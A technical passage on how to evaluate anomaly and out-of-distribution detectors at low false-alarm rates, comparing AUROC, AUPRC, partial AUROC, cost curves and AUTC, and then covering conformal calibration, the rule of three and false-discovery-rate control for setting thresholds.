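The objection is that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100% with equal weight, so false-alarm rates above 5% get 95% of the weight. If an operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, only the first thousandth of the plot's width is useful. If a detector lost every detection in that range, its AUROC would fall by at most 0.001.

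The model with two bell curves of equal width shows how much an AUROC can hide:

| AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

At one false alarm per 10,000 normal inputs, the activation-distance detector, which has an AUROC of 0.99, catches a third of the anomalies. A detector with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.95 catches a quarter as many at the same false alarm rate.

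These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curves. If the anomaly scores are three times as spread out as the normal ones, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 69% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, compared with 8% when the spreads are equal. Real detectors can also do worse than the model. According to *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019), measured ROC curves quite commonly dip below the diagonal near one of their ends, where flagging inputs at random would work better.

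AUROC can rank detectors correctly even when its high values mislead an operator. McDermott and colleagues point out that a metric's usefulness for comparison depends on whether it rises with the right improvements, not on how high its values are. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with the higher AUROC is better at every false positive rate. When two ROC curves cross, the ranking no longer holds at every rate.

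### Two detectors with the same area

Suppose detector A scores four fifths of the anomalies higher than any normal input but can't distinguish the remaining fifth from normal inputs. Its ROC curve rises along the left edge to a detection rate of 80%, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. Detector B scores four fifths of the normal inputs lower than any anomaly. The remaining fifth are hard negatives, which resemble anomalies, and B can't distinguish them from actual anomalies. Its curve runs in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top edge at a false-alarm rate of 20%, then stays flat. The region above each curve is a triangle with an area of 0.1, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90.

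| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lowest detection error | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms | 80% | 0.5% |
| FPR95, normal-positive (anomalies missed) | 19% | 75% |
| FPR95, anomaly-positive (normal inputs flagged) | 75% | 19% |

On the day with a million inputs and 100 anomalies, A catches 80 anomalies with no false alarms. B raises about 160,000 false alarms to catch as many, and at most one in 2,000 of its alarms is correct at any threshold. B is better for an operator who must catch every anomaly and has an easy way to recheck flagged inputs, because it catches all 100 by flagging a fifth of the stream, while A has to flag everything. The two conventions for FPR95 rank A and B in opposite orders because each measures a different end of the curve.

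Real curves are less extreme, but they often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, explains that researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, often successive versions of one method, whose curves are likely to cross. He cites a 1998 comparison in which only one of ten data sets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

### Hand's objection and the reply

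Beyond the problem of crossing curves, Hand's main objection is that AUROC in effect weights mistakes differently for each classifier being compared. He likens this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on who is being measured.

His argument starts from the cost of mistakes. Let c be the cost of a false alarm as a share of the cost of a false alarm and a miss added together, so that c = 1/2 means they cost the same and c = 1/6 means that a miss costs five times as much. At prevalence π, the average loss per input is

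loss = c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR).

If the detector's scores are converted into probabilities, so that one fifth of the inputs with a score of 0.2 are anomalies, the threshold with the lowest loss is c. This is because an alarm is worth raising when the probability of an anomaly exceeds the false alarm's share of the cost. Since nobody knows c in advance, a researcher can average the lowest loss over a range of values for c, weighted by how likely each value seems. Hand showed that if the weights are the detector's distribution of scores, this average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). Ranking detectors by AUROC therefore ranks them by average loss, but with weights that differ between detectors.

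The two detectors with crossing curves are an example. On a balanced test set, detector A gives 40% of inputs a probability of 1 and the other 60% a probability of 1/6. Its AUROC therefore puts 60% of the weight on the case where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. B gives 40% of inputs a probability of 0 and 60% a probability of 5/6, which puts 60% of the weight on the case where a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. The remaining weight falls on cases where one kind of mistake carries no penalty, and these add no loss for either detector. The two AUROCs are equal only because each assumes a different relative severity for the two mistakes. If a miss is five times as bad for both detectors, B's loss is a fifth of A's, and the ratio reverses if a false alarm is five times as bad.

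Hand's replacement, the H measure, averages the loss with the same weights for every detector and rescales the result so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no separation. He proposed default weights that peak where both mistakes are equally serious, and admitted that this choice was arbitrary. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) recommend moving the peak to c = π, which treats missing a member of the rarer class as more serious. The weights are still broad, so at a prevalence of one in 10,000 the average value of c is about a third, which treats a false alarm as half as serious as a miss. With these weights, H is about 0.80 for detector A and almost zero for B.

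Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs. They consider this too optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one on new data. Suppose instead that the operator picks an input at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. With all balances of cost and prevalence equally likely, the expected loss is

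(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4,

and the weights are the same for every detector. They add that Hand's criticism never touched AUROC as a measure of ranking.

The reply shows that AUROC can be coherent, but it assumes a strange operator who uses the score of a random input as the threshold. Because the threshold is random, even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4. Every share of flagged inputs is also equally likely, so on the million-input day the operator would raise half a million alarms on average and have about a 0.1% chance of raising 1,000 or fewer. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, accept that AUROC is coherent when an outside limit, such as the number of staff available for screening, fixes the share of cases to be flagged but that share is still unknown. They conclude that treating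 all shares as equally likely is seldom if ever appropriate.

*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) also rejects Hand's solution, calling his assumptions about costs arbitrary, but finds AUROC of limited value for evaluating classifiers too. Both derivations agree that AUROC averages over thresholds. When anomalies are rare, this matters more than the dispute over coherence, because nearly all of those thresholds raise far more alarms than anybody could check.

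### What AUPRC weights

The case for precision-recall curves over ROC curves is usually traced to Davis and Goadrich, who compared the two in 2006, and to Saito and Rehmsmeier, who argued in 2015 that precision-recall curves are more informative when one class is rare. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, explain that the ROC curve divides false alarms by the number of normal inputs, which is huge when anomalies are rare, while precision compares them with the number of anomalies caught. Suppose a better detector still catches 58 of the day's 100 anomalies but halves the false alarms from 1,000 to 500. Its point on the ROC plot moves left by 0.05% of the plot's width, too little to notice, while precision rises from 5.5% to 10.4%.

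McDermott and colleagues agree that AUPRC has its uses but deny that it is generally the better metric for imbalanced data. They write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. Draw an anomaly at random and use its score t as the threshold. Let FPR(t) be the false-alarm rate at that threshold, A(t) the share of all inputs that score above it, and E the average over anomalies. Then

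AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / A(t)].

In the example with four anomalies and six normal inputs, the false-alarm rates at the four anomalies are 0, 0, 1/6 and 2/6. Their average is 0.125, so the AUROC is 0.875. AUPRC first divides each rate by A(t), the share of inputs flagged at that point, including the anomaly at the threshold. These shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, giving an AUPRC of 0.854. Apart from the constant factor for prevalence, this division is the only difference between the formulas. It makes false alarms count for more at high thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs.

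A second theorem applies this to single mistakes, meaning a normal input ranked directly above an anomaly. Correcting the order of such a pair raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is ranked, but raises AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher. The ten inputs contain two such pairs. Correcting either one raises AUROC by 1/24, or 0.042. Correcting the pair at 6.8 and 6.2 raises average precision by 0.063, and correcting the pair at 4.5 and 3.8 raises it by 0.033.

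Their advice follows from these weights. AUROC suits comparing detectors with no particular use in mind, where there is no reason to prefer one correction to another. It also suits uses in which misses are very serious, such as early cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and corrections among the highest scores don't change which patients the test misses. AUPRC suits uses in which false alarms are the more serious mistake, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

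They also warn that AUPRC can favor one group over another. If anomalies are much more common at one site than at another, the corrections that raise the joint AUPRC most are likely to be at the first site. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version it worsened the other group's ranking. On real data the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

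Papers often claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data without citing a source that supports it. McDermott's team found the claim in 424 papers, of which 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. The papers most often credited Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance, but not that the area under it is a better basis for choosing between models.

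The rebuttal corrects that slogan convincingly, but its claim that class imbalance is not what separates the two metrics goes too far. The flagged share A(t) includes the anomalies that the detector catches, so on a balanced test set it can't get very small unless the detector also catches very little. When anomalies are rare, A(t) is almost the same as the false-alarm rate and can differ by a factor of a thousand between two useful thresholds. Rarity therefore makes AUPRC weight the top of the ranking much more heavily. The advice on serious misses also overlooks the common case of an operator who can check only, say, 1,000 of a million inputs. That limit forces a high threshold however serious a miss would be.

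### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

AUPRC has a simpler defect, which is that it reflects the prevalence in the test set. Siblini and colleagues remove it by recalculating precision as if the prevalence were some chosen value π₀ instead of the test set's π:

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)).

Each false alarm in the test counts as k false alarms at the new prevalence, for the same number of anomalies caught. Averaging this precision over the anomalies gives average precision at π₀. For the ten inputs π is 0.4, so a chosen prevalence of 1% gives k = 66. Precision at the four anomalies changes from 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67 to 1, 1, 0.043 and 0.029, and the average drops from 0.854 to 0.518. Correcting the higher of the two misordered pairs now adds 0.239 to the average, and correcting the lower one adds 0.007. The first correction therefore adds about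 34 times as much as the second, compared with about twice as much on the original test set.

An older way to reach the same target is to discard test examples at random until the prevalence is right, repeat this many times and average the results. Siblini's team got nearly identical values from the two methods on a set of card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. But the formula uses every test example. Abbasi and colleagues use it to rank detectors of hijacked AI agents. They report that discarding attacks in an earlier version of their study made one confidence interval about two and a half times as wide.

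The same correction works for the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, uses F1 at a chosen prevalence. The activation-distance detector, which catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test set and 0.004 when one input in 10,000 is an anomaly.

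The evaluator must choose π₀, and the choice can determine which detector ranks first. Siblini's team found that most metrics rank models similarly when the classes are fairly balanced, but their rankings often differ when positives make up less than 1% of the data. On those imbalanced sets, setting π₀ to 0.5 produced rankings closer to AUROC's than to ordinary AUPRC's. For deployment, the team recommends setting π₀ to the lowest prevalence the operator expects, which shows worst-case performance.

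When π₀ is low, the result also depends heavily on very few normal inputs. Suppose a test set has 10,000 normal images and one of them scores above every anomaly. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, that image cuts precision from 100% to 50% at the threshold that catches every anomaly, and by more at stricter thresholds. If the image was mislabeled, the whole result may be an artifact of that error.

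Average precision is an average over all detection rates, so very different detectors can have the same value, even when it is measured with plenty of data. One detector can score 0.5 by catching half the anomalies without false alarms but failing to tell the rest from normal inputs. Another can score 0.5 because half its alarms are correct at every threshold, up to full detection. An operator who can check 200 alarms a day for 100 anomalies would much prefer the second, which would find all 100 instead of about 50.

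### Measuring only the low end of the ROC curve

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false-alarm rate. Dividing this area by the maximum gives the average detection rate over that range. With a maximum of 0.1%, this average is also the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a normal input drawn at random from the top-scoring 0.1% of normal inputs. At that maximum, the equal-width model gives about 47% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and about 16% for one with an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A gets 80% and detector B gets 0.25%.

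Partial AUROC averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates up to a chosen maximum. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on prevalence, and it leaves out the false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. However, the maximum is a matter of judgment, and results from papers that use different maximums can't be compared. The average also includes thresholds stricter than the operator needs.

The detection rate at one fixed, low false-alarm rate is easier to interpret, because a reader can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the precision at any prevalence from the two rates. The false-alarm rate has to be low enough for the intended use. One of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited reports the detection rate at 1% false alarms. That would be too lenient for a stream with one anomaly per 10,000 inputs, where even a detector that caught every anomaly would have a precision of about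 1%.

If two detectors are compared at a single false-alarm rate, their ranking may reverse at a slightly different rate. Reporting results at several fixed rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, largely solves this, but it requires a table where researchers would prefer one number. Small test sets are a harder problem. With 10,000 normal inputs, a rate of 0.01% is one input, and a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 0.01% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in the test. AUROC uses every pair of an anomaly and a normal input, so it can be estimated far more precisely from the same test set.

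### Expected cost

An operator who can put a price on mistakes doesn't need any of these averages. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs M, the cost of a day is the number of false alarms plus M times the number of misses. For the activation-distance detector on the million-input day, three thresholds compare as follows:

| Cost of a miss | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 58% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 21% detection, 0.002% false alarms | No detector |
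|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,045 | 1,420 | 811 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 54,995 | 43,000 | 79,021 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 99,995 | 421,000 | 790,021 | 1,000,000 |

Each threshold has the lowest loss in one row. In the first row, two of the three thresholds are worse than having no detector. AUROC can't show this because it is 0.99 throughout.

The obvious difficulty is finding M. Hand considers such costs extremely hard to determine even in banking, where one might expect them to be known, and notes that they change with economic conditions. A cost curve avoids committing to one value by plotting the lowest achievable loss against all of them. Its horizontal axis is what Flach and colleagues call skew, the share of the total weight that falls on anomalies:

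z = πM / (πM + 1 − π), loss = z × (1 − TPR) + (1 − z) × FPR.

When anomalies are rare, only the product of prevalence and M matters in practice. If anomalies become ten times rarer and ten times worse to miss, the best threshold stays almost the same. With one anomaly per 10,000 and a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, z is about 0.09. An operator who knows M only to within a factor of ten can compare detectors over the corresponding range of z and see whether one has the lower loss throughout.

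Summarizing a cost curve by the area under it again requires a choice of weights. Flach's team shows that Hand's H measure is a variant of this area, with different weights and a dependence on prevalence. They see no stronger justification for his weights than for uniform ones. But uniform weights give an average skew of one half, at which missing every anomaly costs as much as flagging every normal input. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, those two costs are equal only when about one input in a thousand is an anomaly.

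### Separation between the scores

All the measures so far depend only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that order isn't enough. They imagine two detectors that both rank every anomaly above every normal input. The first leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores, while in the second the groups almost touch. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors with the second detector and none with the first. An operator who has to set one threshold in advance for unknown kinds of anomalies would choose the first.

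The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) requires scores between 0 and 1. It averages the areas under two curves, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. Lower is better. A detector that scores every normal input 0 and every anomaly 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that gives both groups the same distribution of scores has an AUTC of 0.5.

These areas have a simple meaning. The area under the false-alarm curve is the mean score of normal inputs, and the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the mean score of anomalies. Therefore

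AUTC = ½ × (1 + mean normal score − mean anomaly score).

AUTC measures the distance between the average score of normal images and the average score of anomalies. When anomalies are rare, the false alarms come from the extreme normal scores, which hardly affect an average. In an example from Humblot-Renaux and her co-authors, the detector ODIN had an AUTC of 33.6% on one set of anomalies, and another detector had a better (lower) AUTC of 26.4%. But when both were set to flag 5% of normal images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the anomalies and the other detector missed 14.1%.

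The paper that proposed AUTC lists a further weakness, which is that the metric changes when the scores are rescaled. Suppose the Mahalanobis distance D is 5 for every normal input and 10 for every anomaly. Dividing D by 10 puts the scores between 0 and 1 and gives an AUTC of 0.25. Using D² and dividing by 100 gives 0.125. The second detector looks twice as good, but both can raise exactly the same alarms. An operator who sets the threshold by rank, for example above 99.9% of held-out normal scores, would notice no difference.

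The concern behind AUTC is still reasonable, but the AUTC paper's other recommendation addresses it better. The paper advises fixing one threshold without using the test anomalies, keeping it for every anomaly set, and reporting the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold. This directly tests whether a threshold still works when the anomalies change.

### Comparing methods and choosing a detector

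If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every false-alarm rate, it scores better on AUROC, partial AUROC and average precision at any prevalence, and it is never the worse choice, however serious a miss is. It can still score worse on AUTC. The choice of metric matters when the curves cross, and the right metric then depends on which part of the curve somebody will use.

AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally. The best argument for reporting it in research papers is that this avoids assumptions about how the detector will be used, but equal weighting is itself an assumption, and an implausible one for a detector meant to raise alarms rarely. Even a researcher who knows nothing else about future users can assume that they will rarely accept flagging a tenth of all normal inputs. AUROC remains useful for comparison with older work and on small test sets. Reporting detection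 rates at a few low false-alarm rates alongside it lets readers calculate precision for themselves, though the number of normal test inputs limits how low those rates can go.

An operator who knows how many alarms the staff can check doesn't need a summary number. If the staff can check 1,000 alarms among a million inputs, the operator can compare detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, detector A catches 80 of 100 anomalies and B will probably catch one at most. Hand and Anagnostopoulos make the same point about screening, where summary measures are relevant only when the share of cases to be flagged is unknown.

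## Setting the threshold and bounding the false-alarm rate

An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% has to work out, from a limited amount of data, which threshold produces it.

### Normal inputs or known anomalies

The operator can set the threshold using data from either class. With held-out normal inputs, the operator picks a score that few of them exceed, which sets the false-alarm rate. With known anomalies, the operator picks a score that most of them exceed, which sets the detection rate for that kind of anomaly. Either method leaves the other rate undetermined. The two versions of FPR95 also differ in which class is used to set the threshold.

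Future anomalies may not resemble the known ones. In the model with two bell curves, the activation-distance detector scores anomalies an average of 3.29 standard deviations above normal inputs, and a threshold at 1.645 catches 95% of them. If the next kind of anomaly averages 2 standard deviations above normal, the same threshold catches 64%, and at 1 standard deviation it catches 26%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

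Rare anomalies are also hard to collect. If a threshold catches all 300 anomalies in a sample of one kind, we can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of that kind. At one anomaly per 10,000 inputs, finding 300 would require checking about three million inputs.

Known anomalies can shape the score as well as the threshold. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish detectors that train or tune on example anomalies from detectors that use only normal data. An early Mahalanobis detector that uses several layers of a network is in the first group, because it weights the layers using example anomalies. A threshold meant to limit false alarms has to be set using normal data, but known anomalies are still useful for estimating what it would catch.

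### Conformal p-values

Conformal calibration turns held-out normal scores into a threshold with a provable limit on false alarms. It works for any detector and doesn't assume bell curves. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied its guarantees when one calibration set serves many tests. They give anomalies low scores, so the steps below reverse their inequality:

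1. Set aside n normal inputs that played no part in building the detector. These are the calibration set.
2. Score all n of them.
3. Score the new input, and count the calibration inputs that score at least as high.
4. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
5. Flag the input if p ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

Suppose the calibration set is the six normal inputs from the ten-input example, with scores of 6.8, 4.5, 3.1, 2.6, 1.9 and 1.2. One of them scores at least as high as a new input with a score of 5.0, so p is 2/7, or 0.29. A new input with a score of 9.1 scores higher than all six, so its p is 1/7, or 0.14, the lowest value possible. With α at 10%, this detector would never raise an alarm. The lowest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs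 to raise any alarm.

A normal input triggers an alarm with probability at most α if the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new input is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top α(n + 1) places with probability at most α. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored higher than all six calibration inputs would have a p-value of zero and trigger an alarm at any α, even though a normal input scores that high one time in seven.

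Calibrating on images the model was trained on can break the condition, because a network tends to respond differently to images it has already seen. Magesh's team drew 5,000 calibration images from the training set of each image collection, which is safe only if the classifier had not trained on those images. The false-alarm rates they measured did stay below the bound in all four settings.

### The luck of one calibration set

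The probability in this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. If many operators each collected one calibration set, their false-alarm rates would average α or less, but any one operator's rate would depend on the set they collected and could be well above α.

The size of this effect follows from the ranking. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α, rounded down. The rule flags every input that scores above the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so the true false-alarm rate is the share of all normal inputs above that score. Bates and colleagues cite the result that this share follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whose mean is ℓ/(n + 1).

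With n = 10,000 and a target of 1 in 10,000, ℓ is 1, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true false-alarm rate exceeds x only if none of the 10,000 calibration inputs came from the top-scoring share x of normal inputs, which has probability (1 − x)^10,000. About 5% of operators therefore get a rate more than three times the target (x = 3 in 10,000), and 37% get a rate above the target (x = 1 in 10,000).

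| Calibration inputs | One set in twenty gives fewer than | One set in twenty gives more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 300 |
| 30,000 | 27 | 210 |
| 100,000 | 54 | 157 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 117 |

The table gives false alarms per million normal inputs when the target is 100. On the million-input day, the activation-distance detector at exactly the target rate would catch 33 of the 100 anomalies and raise 100 false alarms, for a precision of 25%. An operator with an unlucky set of 10,000 would set a lower threshold and get 300 false alarms. The detector would then catch 44 anomalies, but precision would fall to 13%.

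Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked whether true false-alarm rates follow the Beta distribution on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 10%, and measured the true rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates scattered around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had nearly the theoretical parameters. The paper's formula for the p-value has the inequality reversed, but a later equation has it right.

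At 10%, however, the theory predicts that 95% of the rates fall between 9.4% and 10.6%, a spread few operators would notice. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), which is 3% in this test and 100% for a target of 1 in 10,000. The same images could have been used to test the lower target, with about 52 false alarms per calibration set on average.

Bates and colleagues propose raising the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every α simultaneously for a chosen share, 1 − δ, of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10%, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.001 to 0.0046, and one of 0.025 to 0.038. The lowest corrected p-value in this version is about 2 ln(1/δ)/n, where n is the number of calibration inputs, so with δ = 5% an operator would need about 60,000 of them for any input to get a corrected p-value as low as 1 in 10,000.

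### Conservative versions of AUROC and FPR95

The same bound can correct published metrics, because the false-alarm rates in a benchmark are also estimates from a finite set of normal inputs. Novello's team replace the measured false-alarm rate at every threshold with its upper bound and redraw the ROC curve. They call the area under the new curve the conformal AUROC. Their conformal FPR95, which treats anomalies as the positives, is the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

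They recalculated the results of 18 detectors on OpenOOD with δ = 1%. For a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training image, tested on CIFAR-10 against similar-looking anomalies, AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7% and FPR95 rose from 34.5% to 36.7%. Most AUROCs fell by one to two points, which is more than the gap between many leading detectors. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the two best detectors of similar-looking anomalies were 0.06 points apart, and each lost about 1.5 points. Some corrections were drastic on ADBench, a benchmark where many data sets are much smaller. On one fraud data set, a nearest-neighbor detector's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.68, even with the looser δ of 5%.

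A direct comparison of two detectors can be more precise than either detector's figure alone, because both scored the same normal images and an unrepresentative image probably affected both. These corrections therefore do not show that the detectors' ranking is due to chance. The correction covers only the normal inputs and assumes the measured detection rate is accurate. For an operator, the method is mainly useful for the corrected false-alarm rate it gives at the chosen threshold.

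### The rule of three

An operator who cares about one threshold needs less data than a bound for all thresholds requires. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is r, and the detector raises no alarm on n independent normal inputs. The probability of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is so high that this probability is below 5%, the clean result would be a surprise, so the operator can rule out that value of r with 95% confidence. The highest rate still possible solves

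(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Supporting a claim of at most 1 false alarm in 10,000 takes about 30,000 normal inputs with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, the operator needs about 47,000 inputs in total, and if there are two, about 63,000. A test with no false alarms on 10,000 normal images, the size of many benchmark test sets, supports only a claim of at most 3 in 10,000.

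The operator can use the 30,000 inputs to test a threshold fixed before seeing them, or as the calibration set, with their highest score as the threshold. It isn't valid to try many detectors or thresholds on the same inputs and report the one that happened to raise no alarm.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applies this reasoning to cameras that inspect factory products. With 150 normal calibration images, the lowest false-alarm limit that the method can certify at 95% confidence is 1.98%, and certifying a limit of 1% takes 299 images. For a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 142nd-lowest of the 150 scores, so only eight scores (5.3%) lie above it. On new normal images, average false-alarm rates were between 4.8% and 6.8% across three detectors and three kinds of image. On a second data set,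 one of six runs exceeded the limit, with a rate of 12.3%, which a 95% guarantee permits.

Being confident that the false-alarm rate is below the limit requires a stricter threshold, which misses more anomalies. With 30,000 calibration inputs and the highest score as the threshold, the false-alarm rate averages 1 in 30,000, a third of the certified limit. In the bell-curve model, the activation-distance detector catches about 24% of anomalies at that rate, compared with 33% at the limit of 1 in 10,000. A larger calibration set reduces this loss because it allows a lower threshold, such as the fifth-highest score with 100,000 inputs.

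The calculation also assumes independent inputs, so counting video frames can overstate the sample size. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and 30,000 of them at 30 frames per second make up less than 17 minutes of video, which provides far less evidence than 30,000 separate scenes.

### Bounding the share of false alarms among alarms

For a batch of inputs, the false-discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share set to zero if there are no alarms. It is closer than the false-alarm rate to what the staff experience.

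The usual way to control the false discovery rate (FDR) is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator collects a batch of m inputs, computes their p-values and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a bound q on the FDR, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. If all m inputs were normal, about kq of them would have p-values below kq/m by chance, which is a share q of the k alarms. The procedure adapts to prevalence because the cutoff rises when a batch contains many low p-values.

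Conformal p-values all depend on one calibration set, so if that set happens to contain few high scores, every p-value in the batch comes out too low. Bates and colleagues proved that the bound still holds on average over calibration sets. But the shared set raises the false-alarm rate of another common method, Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any anomaly. When the batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, the rate approaches 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. For a session of 50 steps and 10,000 calibration inputs, the formula from Bates and colleagues gives barely more than 5%, but it ignores the dependence between steps within a session.

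Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains 10 anomalies, and the operator wants at most 10% of alarms to be false. To flag ten inputs, the procedure needs ten p-values of at most 10 × 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this takes about 10,000 calibration inputs. All ten flagged inputs must outscore every calibration input, and if only nine do, the procedure raises no alarm. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a hundred inputs would have to outscore the whole calibration set.

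The activation-distance detector would usually raise no alarm here, because only about three of the ten anomalies and one normal input would outscore all 10,000 calibration inputs. More calibration data would help, but under the bell-curve model, the detector would catch only about two of the ten anomalies even with an unlimited amount.

The procedure flags nothing unless it can flag at least a share 1/(q(n + 1)) of the batch. Bates and colleagues tested it on seven real data sets with at most 2,000 calibration inputs (n) and a bound (q) of 20%, so the minimum share was about 0.25% or more. Anomalies made up 10% of every test batch, but only 0.17% of all transactions in their credit card data were fraudulent. At that prevalence, even a perfect detector would usually have flagged nothing.

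At 10% anomalies, the average share of false alarms on the card data was 19.1%, within the bound. In the worst tenth of calibration sets, it was 22.8% or more. The stricter p-values lowered that 22.8% to 20.2%, but they also lowered the detection rate from 68% to 61%. On a set of handwritten digits, they lowered the detection rate from 42% to 10%.

The FDR can also be low while most alarms over a month are false. Suppose that ten of 1,000 batches contain a single anomaly each, and the detector catches all ten. In a batch without anomalies every alarm is false, so a bound of 10% allows one such batch in ten to raise an alarm. The month could then have 99 batches with false alarms and only ten real detections, while the share of false alarms, averaged over all batches, is still about 10%. The operator can avoid this by using batches large enough to contain several anomalies each, but larger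 batches delay the alarms because the procedure can't raise any until the batch is complete.

Newer methods are designed to detect more anomalies within the same bound. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use the fact that anomalies often cluster, as when attacks on a network concentrate in certain hours. They pair each input in the batch with a known normal input and give both the same weight, based on the time or place. They then estimate the number of false alarms by counting how often the known normal input looks more anomalous than its partner. The guarantee requires only that each normal input in the batch be exchangeable with its partner, which is a weaker condition than requiring the whole set to be exchangeable.

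The method needs as many extra normal inputs as the batch contains. Its estimate adds 1 to the count of false alarms, so a bound of 10% allows either no alarms or at least ten. The method therefore suits a large batch with clusters of anomalies much better than a stream with one anomaly per 10,000 inputs.

### Several detectors at once

No single detector catches every kind of anomaly, and combining detectors' scores can hide an anomaly. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an anomaly that raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, which leaves their sum unchanged. Judging each score separately avoids this problem, but the false alarms can add up. Eleven detectors that each flag 0.1% of normal inputs can together flag up to 1.1% of them.

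The simplest remedy is to divide the limit by the number of detectors. For a total of 1 in 10,000, each of eleven detectors may flag 1 normal input in 110,000, and so needs about 110,000 calibration inputs before it can raise an alarm. Magesh's team use a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the K p-values of a single input and flags it if, for some i, the i-th lowest is at most

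α × i / (C × K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C keeps the bound valid under any dependence between the scores, and the margin ε makes it hold for most individual calibration sets, if they are large enough. With eleven scores and ε = 1, a single high score raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about α/66. The cutoff is more lenient when several scores are moderately high.

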